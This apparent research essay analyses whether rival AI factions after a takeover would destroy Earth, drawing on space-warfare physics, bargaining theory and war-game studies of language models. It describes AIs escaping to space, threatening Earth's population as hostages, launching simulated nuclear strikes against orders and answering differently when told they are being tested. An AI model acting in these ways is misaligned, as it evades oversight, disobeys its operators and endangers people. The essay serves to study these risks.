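Earth's gravity favours whoever is above it. Lifting a kilogram of rock off the Moon takes about 3 megajoules, and the rock gains about 60 megajoules as it falls to Earth, roughly the energy of 15 kg of TNT. Sending the same rock from Earth to the Moon takes about 60 megajoules. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports that the scientist Ian Crawford and the novelist Stephen Baxter pointed to this weakness. Gravity matters most for slow objects, because it adds only about 30% to the energy of an asteroid already approaching at 20 km a second.

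*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum post, describes a scenario in which the people in charge of friendly AIs keep them on Earth while a hostile AI escapes and gathers resources in space. The hostile AI could build a laser with a beam wider than the planet or direct a large asteroid at it, and the AIs on Earth could not stop either. The post concludes that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest.

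A commenter replied that large structures in space are fragile, and that a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck a thin, wide laser before it was finished. The commenter expected the side on Earth to have the advantage until its rival could draw on far more energy. The post's author mostly agreed but thought the hostile AI could build farther away. Both may be right about different periods. The post's argument also depends on the defenders staying at home, and two factions fighting over the solar system would not be limited in that way.

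To heat the whole planet by doubling the power it receives from the Sun, an attacker would need a beam with thousands of times the power humanity now uses. By the time an attacker had that much industry, Earth would have at most about 1% of all industry, measured by power, if its factories had stopped growing when their waste heat caused 3°C of warming. Denying Earth to a rival would then raise the attacker's chance of winning by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Attacks on particular sites would become possible much sooner. A beam of about 430 gigawatts, 2% of present energy use, would light a patch 2 km across a hundred times more brightly than the midday Sun.

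*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a 2024 analysis by the charity Founders Pledge, argues that asteroid weapons favour the defender. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.) Making an asteroid hit Earth takes far more precision than making it miss, and defenders would have months to push it away before it arrived. An attacker might also want Earth's resources for itself, and one able to move large asteroids could probably build better weapons, such as beams.

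A faction that had given up on Earth would not care that the damage was indiscriminate, or that the planet would be useless afterwards. But the defender could still deflect the asteroid unless it had no working spacecraft.

Weapons in space would also affect when a losing faction acted. A faction that could still hit Earth after leaving would not have to wreck it first, and could use the threat to bargain. But its rival would use the time to build defences and move industry elsewhere. In the case where industry was split evenly between Earth and space, destroying Earth's share at once raised the departing faction's chance of winning from 12.5% to 25%. If it waited, and had only a 50% chance of being able to destroy that industry later, its chance of winning would be about 19%. Waiting would be better only if the faction expected to gain more from bargaining than the 6 points it gave up.

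### Greenblatt's estimate and the poisoned wells

Ryan Greenblatt, who has estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill, thinks there is about an 80% chance that war in space favours the defender. He gave the figure in an online discussion of "locusts", AIs that want only to spread. He argued that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small part of what they yield, because distances are large and travel is resource-intensive. If so, leaving the locusts unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value.

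Greenblatt acknowledged the objection that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they cannot change course quickly enough to dodge. A defender would then have to use less efficient ones, and would lose output even if nobody attacked. He gave reasons for the 80% figure but no calculation, and he was thinking about resources across a galaxy, so the figure is weak evidence about Earth.

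Another participant asked how Greenblatt's view fitted with vacuum decay, and what definition of defence dominance left out "poisoning the wells". Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Greenblatt thought it about 40% likely that someone could trigger this. He replied that he meant only that the first to arrive could defend resources with little effort against others who wanted them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so he treated it separately.

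That definition leaves out scorched earth too, because a faction that wrecks Earth as it retreats no longer wants the planet's resources. Even if Greenblatt is right that conquest in space rarely gains more than it uses up, Earth could still be easy to ruin.

Strong defences elsewhere would reduce a losing side's incentive to ruin Earth, but only if they were very strong. In the worked example, a retreating side with 10 units of strength faces a rival with 30 and can destroy 20 units of industry that the rival would otherwise capture. If each of the retreating side's units counts ten times as much in defending its remaining bases, destroying the industry raises its chance of survival from 67% to 77%. The gain drops below 2 percentage points only when each unit counts about a hundred times as much. A faction spread out beyond Neptune might have that advantage, but one with a few bases on the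 Moon almost certainly would not.

If defenders have the advantage in space, Earth could even become more important early on. Wiblin argues that if nobody can dislodge an established owner, whoever settles a place first will keep it. The faction holding Earth's factories could launch the most machines and claim the most territory, so a rival would have a strong reason to stop it before all the territory was claimed.

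### Deudney's warning

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a broader case against spreading into space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He expects settlements on many worlds to form a system of independent powers with no authority above them, which would be highly prone to total war and would leave Earth at many disadvantages. He was writing about human societies that gradually grow apart in culture and biology, whereas rival AI factions would start out as enemies.

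Deudney also worries about Earth orbit. According to Kenneth Roy's 2020 review of the book, Deudney thinks a country with unchallenged control of orbit could strike anywhere within minutes and dictate to all other countries. He calls orbit "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building", as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space*. An AI faction that controlled orbit could also decide who left the planet and what they took.

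In *Planet wars*, a 2022 essay in Open Forum, Deudney writes that the technology for steering an asteroid away from Earth is nearly the same as the technology for steering one towards it. In 1964, two astronomers proposed a "planetoid bomb", an asteroid 2 to 8 km wide that a country would keep as a deterrent. Deudney wants a consortium of leading states, staffed by members of their armed forces, to have sole legal authority over moving asteroids.

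His critics mostly dispute how likely war is. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* argues that plentiful resources would make wars over them obsolete, and that people in fragile habitats would avoid provoking their neighbours. Both arguments are weaker for AI factions, because a faction may still fight over who controls plentiful resources, and machines do not need air-filled habitats. Bayesian Investor's 2023 review of *Dark Skies* points out that Britain fought its overseas settler colonies for only about 11 years in four centuries. This is decent evidence that distance need not lead to war, but it has little bearing on two sides that are already fighting.

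Crawford accepts that unregulated expansion would be dangerous. In *Brightening the Skies*, he proposes a federal government for the planets, with each world running its own affairs under common rules. Factions already at war would first have to agree to stop fighting, and each would need a way to verify that the other had complied.

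## Whether rival AI factions would make a deal instead

Two AI factions at war over Earth would both do better to agree on roughly the outcome the war would produce, because fighting destroys part of what is at stake. States in a dispute have the same reason to make a deal, but some go to war anyway.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most explanations of war don't show what kept the sides from finding a settlement that all of them would have preferred. Showing that each side hoped to gain by fighting isn't enough to explain a war.

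In his example, two players must divide $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. This range exists because war destroys value, and it widens as war becomes more destructive.

The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. And it must be possible to divide the prize in any proportion.

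### Why bargains fail

If both players were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split could satisfy them both. Rational opponents should disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but both gain by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more about its own army than Russia did, but it could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. Russia refused to compromise with a country it thought would not dare attack.

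A losing AI faction might have explosives hidden under chip factories, or bases its rival had not found. It might keep them secret because revealing their locations would let the rival remove them, and the rival might then underestimate the faction's chances. Suppose the faction thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, the rival thinks that chance is 10%, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The faction would then expect to get 32% of the prize by fighting, and the rival would expect 72%. No deal could give both sides at least that much, because the shares add up to 104%.

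Fearon's other main explanation for war is that the two sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. He describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on it. Peace cannot hold if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the prize. For example, if a faction would win 60% of the time by striking first and 35% by striking second, and each side's losses from war equaled a tenth of the prize, no division would be safe. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since states lived with the same weapons for years before fighting, but factions a few light-seconds apart would have less warning than any state has had.

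A rival's growth causes a similar problem. A side that expects to weaken may attack now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. The side gaining strength would promise not to use its advantage, but nothing would hold it to the promise. The disputed thing can also be a source of strength, such as high ground or an industrial region. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

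Fearon was less convinced that wars happen because the thing at stake, such as a throne, can't be divided. Sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that the problem in these cases is also that sides may break their promises. Two sides could always draw lots at the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser of the draw could still break the deal and fight.

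### What carries over from AI against humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AIs of roughly equal power. He gives three reasons to expect bargaining to fail more often than it does between states, but only some of his arguments also apply to two AI factions.

Goldstein's first reason is that the sides would disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and AIs may behave unexpectedly in new conditions. The same problems would apply between AI factions. But Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to interpret the same evidence differently, and some humans to assume that they could not lose to a machine. Factions built from similar models would probably disagree less, and could run the same war games on the same data.

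His second reason, sudden changes in power, applies almost completely to AIs. They could improve themselves, and new abilities can appear abruptly as developers add computing power. A faction that allowed its rival to keep improving would be agreeing to its own decline. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more hopeful, suggesting that AIs could search through more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements and act as mediators, but it also warns that they might create harder cooperation problems than the ones they solved.

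The third reason concerns limits on a war that has already begun. Goldstein borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that enemies keep to limits both can easily recognise, such as a river, a coastline or a ban on gas. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. On those figures, a side can expect to gain from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

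Goldstein thinks humans and AIs at war would lack shared limits on destruction because they are so different. Armies avoid scorched earth partly to protect their own farms and homes, and AIs might have no equivalent. Two AI factions would both have data centres, mines and launch sites to protect, so they could find limits more easily. But those limits would not cover people. Neither faction would have civilians of its own, so neither would gain from a deal to spare them.

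He also revives a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that enemies publish lists of what each would destroy in return for a given attack. A faction could announce that it would wreck one of its departing rival's asteroid mines for every power station the rival wrecked on Earth. That threat would protect power stations only while the rival still had mines within reach.

### A deal about Earth alone

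In the worked example, the retreating side has 10 units of strength and its rival has 30. Destroying the 20 units of contested industry raises the retreating side's chance of winning from 17% to 25%. The rival could instead offer it part of the industry to leave the rest intact. The retreating side would need 5 units, which would also give it a 25% chance. The rival would then have a 75% chance, the same as if the industry had been destroyed, so it would never give up more than 5 units.

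Fearon's argument that rivals can both gain from a deal depends on war shrinking the prize. If all that matters to each side is who wins, their chances always add up to 100%, so any chance one side gains through destruction, the other loses. The two sides therefore have nothing to gain by agreeing, however much they would destroy. Making demolition harder reduces the concessions needed for a deal, but still leaves no deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

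A deal becomes possible once either side values Earth for a reason other than winning. The table shows the smallest payment the retreating side would accept and the largest its rival would offer. The figures are invented, as in the earlier example.

| What the factions value | Smallest payment accepted | Largest payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| Only winning | 5 units | 5 units |
| Winning, when the winner gets all surviving industry plus 1,000 units from the rest of the solar system | 4.7 | 5.8 |
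| Winning, and the rival values people's survival as much as 1 extra point of its chance | 5 | 5.6 |
| Winning, and the retreating side values people's survival that much | 4.4 | 5 |
| Winning, and one side values people's survival at a billionth of victory | 5 | 5 (less than a ten-millionth of a unit apart) |

Even a weak interest in Earth leaves some room for a deal, but each range is so narrow that a small disagreement about the odds would eliminate it. The last row is close to the faint preference Christiano had in mind when he argued that AIs might spare people.

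### Settling the whole contest

The factions would gain far more by dividing the solar system than by fighting over it. Suppose that fighting to the end would destroy a fifth of its value. If the losing faction could wreck Earth's industry, it could expect to get 20% of the original value from war and its rival 60%, so both would prefer any settlement that gave the losing faction between 20% and 40%. If it could not wreck Earth's industry, the range would be 13% to 33%. The ability to wreck Earth therefore raises the share the losing faction could negotiate by about 7 percentage points, but it gets that extra share only if it leaves Earth alone.

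Risk-averse AIs would be more willing to settle. They would much prefer a guaranteed quarter of the solar system to a 25% chance of all of it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies consider training AIs to be risk-averse about resources. It argues that such AIs would cooperate with humans instead of rebelling if they thought they were more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. If the same held between factions, one with a 25% chance of winning might settle even if it doubted that its rival would keep its word.

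That doubt would be well founded, because the rival would grow faster once it had Earth. Suppose the rival came to have a 95% chance of winning a new war, and that the war would destroy only 5% of the total because its opponent was so weak. War would then be worth about 90% of the total to the rival, so it would have no reason to let the losing faction keep more than about 10%. If the losing faction foresaw this, it would do better to wreck Earth and fight on while war was still worth 20% to it.

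Fearon pointed out that a territory which strengthens its owner causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. The factions could therefore exchange one power station or launch site at a time, each for part of the payment, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. But some assets are hard to divide. If a single plant made the machines that every chip factory needed, whoever held it could cripple them all.

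A neutral enforcer would also help the factions make a deal. They could try to build a separate AI, let both sides inspect it, and give it control of the weapons that could strike Earth. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in it, so hidden information would still be a problem.

### Earth as a hostage

A faction that cares a lot about people is easier to threaten. Suppose the rival in the example values people's survival as much as 10 percentage points of its chance of winning. It would then give up as many as 11 of the 20 units, instead of 5, to keep the retreating side from ruining Earth. People would survive, but the rival would be weaker.

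The outcome would be worse if the retreating faction were the one that cared about the people on Earth. With the same level of concern, it would lose more than it gained by ruining Earth, so it would leave the industry intact and ask for nothing in return. Its rival would then control the planet and could threaten to kill everyone there unless the faction gave up its bases in space. The faction would surrender as many as 6 of its remaining 10 units to save them, and the rival could make the same demand again.

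A faction in either position would gain by hiding its concern for Earth. But if it hid it well, a rival with nothing to gain from Earth's survival might destroy the planet without thinking to offer a deal. Fearon's first explanation of war, that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it, would then apply to how much a faction cares about Earth as well as to how strong it is.

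Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research briefly mention the same danger. An AI might harm people to threaten someone who cares about them, or because another party pays it to. He expects this would probably be worse for the victims than death.

### How much concern would be enough

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 70% likely that this would be enough to save most people from industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation would be large, meaning the AIs would commit more than a thousandth of their resources to it.

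A thousandth would not prevent scorched earth early in a war. When half of all industry was on Earth, the departing faction in the earlier table gained 12.5 percentage points by destroying it, which is 125 times a thousandth. The gain drops below a thousandth only when Earth has less than 0.4% of all industry. So his 70% should not reassure anyone about a war between factions.

A motivation this small might also save people without saving Earth. Greenblatt thinks that an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts scanning people against their will as killing them. Scans would be far easier than living people for a faction to carry if it left in a hurry, assuming the technology existed.

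Levin thinks a takeover would kill about 89% of people, and that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. Including futures in which AIs never take over, he estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a few in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

He compares this with plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some passengers. He also argues that societies absorb damage until their hospitals, power grids and factories fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. He thinks an AI would need oddly balanced preferences to choose a bloodless takeover and then let billions die because of its construction.

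The last argument is weaker for a war between factions. An AI might spare people in peacetime if it cared enough to devote a billionth of its resources to them, but the faction in the table would give up destroying Earth only if it valued them more than an eighth as much as victory. Any level of concern in the very wide range between those two would produce an AI that spared people until it started to lose.

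Outcomes between Levin's extremes also seem more likely in such a war. Demolishing power stations and ports would cause the collapse he describes, but a faction that was leaving would not stay to hunt survivors. The Yellow River flood and the Soviet demolitions killed a great many people, but most of those in their path survived. Whether anyone survived afterwards would depend mainly on the faction that kept Earth.

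### Language models in simulated wars

Nobody has observed rival AI factions bargaining, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

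Every game in Payne's study had a loser, but no model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked either. The opponent backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves for which Payne could see the response.

Deadlines made the models more dangerous. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with a known final turn. All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in a game with a deadline and by a side under threat of defeat. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme step, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

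This looks a little like scorched earth, but those models were trying to win. Under Payne's rules, territory went to whichever side escalated further, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and nothing rewarded a side for leaving things intact. The sides had no way to divide the prize, and a concession could only bring defeat closer, so their refusal to concede is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could gain by settling. The prompts also described the leaders in Cold War terms, and one leader had a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence.

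Other experiments have found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models played out a 14-day crisis with 27 possible moves. All of them escalated early, none de-escalated, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a later study of 12 models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their commanders' orders. If a faction's members disobeyed orders like this, its promises would be even less reliable.

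The wording of a test can change the result a great deal. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, and the models gave 12,800 answers. The average was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score dropped, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 27 to almost zero.

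Without that sentence, the chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths mattered most to 12 of them. The shift came mostly from the models giving less weight to success and public support, with no clear sign that they cared more about civilians. A faction deciding whether to wreck Earth would also be weighing its chance of success and civilian deaths, and no test can show which it would prioritize.

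In these experiments, a model playing a losing president loses nothing when the game ends. It is writing what such a leader might do, in a setting familiar from many stories about nuclear crises. A real faction would have its own goals and may have spent years training against its rival. The experiments are good evidence that current models can reason about threats and bluffs, and that their restraint is fragile, but poor evidence about whether factions would destroy a planet.

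### Paying to harm a rival

Simpler games test whether models will give something up to make another player worse off. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) had eight models choose how many points they and another model would get. In one version, a model could take 5 points and leave its peer 7, while the harshest option was to take 4 and leave the peer 1. Models chose first without any competitive information, then after learning who was ahead, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly picked. The study ran 896 conversations for each set of options.

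Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, and others took as many points as they could. The results don't show whether the models that gave up points did so out of spite or because they wanted to finish first. The prompt included whether each model was ahead or behind, which may have suggested to the models that they were competing.

In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watched one player split 30 points with another and could spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The study concluded that models put emotion ahead of cost when enforcing fairness. Such punishment can make a threat believable and so help keep a bargain.

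*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and can then pay to penalise each other. When people play, penalties raise contributions by about 12 tokens by the final round, but among the models contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models penalised the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, before anyone had done anything to them, and how much a model was penalised in one round had almost no effect on how much it penalised others in the next. These models will evidently pay to harm others, but whom they target and why change from one game to another.

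### How spite could arise

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 Center on Long-Term Risk report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, considers how AI systems could become spiteful. It explains that spite makes bargaining harder. Destruction seems less bad to a spiteful side because the rival suffers too, and winning seems more rewarding because the rival ends up with less.

Fearon's example shows how quickly spite narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If each player counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents, the range of acceptable splits shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each counts it as a loss of a full dollar, only an even split remains, and with any more spite no split is acceptable to both. Two factions that care only about winning are in the same position, so a winner-take-all contest can make even a faction without spite behave as if it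 were spiteful. The two kinds of faction would differ only once they had lost, when the spiteful one would still have a reason to destroy Earth.

Training could accidentally make an AI spiteful. An AI that developers reward for doing better than others can improve its score by making the others do worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* makes this point about contests that reward only the highest-ranked programs. Such contests also favour gambling, because a one-in-ten chance of the top score can be worth more than a reliable score just below it. An AI that prefers gambles would violate another of Fearon's assumptions and might choose war over a fair settlement.

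The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers avoid selecting AIs by their performance relative to others, and remove human feedback that could reward spite. Both steps would take few resources compared with most safety work. The center expects them to matter most if other efforts to align AIs fail, which is also when rival factions are most likely.

Reducing spite could backfire because rivals may offer worse deals to an AI that they think would never accept a loss to hurt them, as *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* acknowledges. A faction that cared about people could then lose ground to one that did not. Macé and his co-authors still think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, partly because it would weaken an AI's position only if others noticed the change. Spite also keeps AIs that share human values from forming alliances, which might be strong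 enough to deter a faction from destroying Earth.
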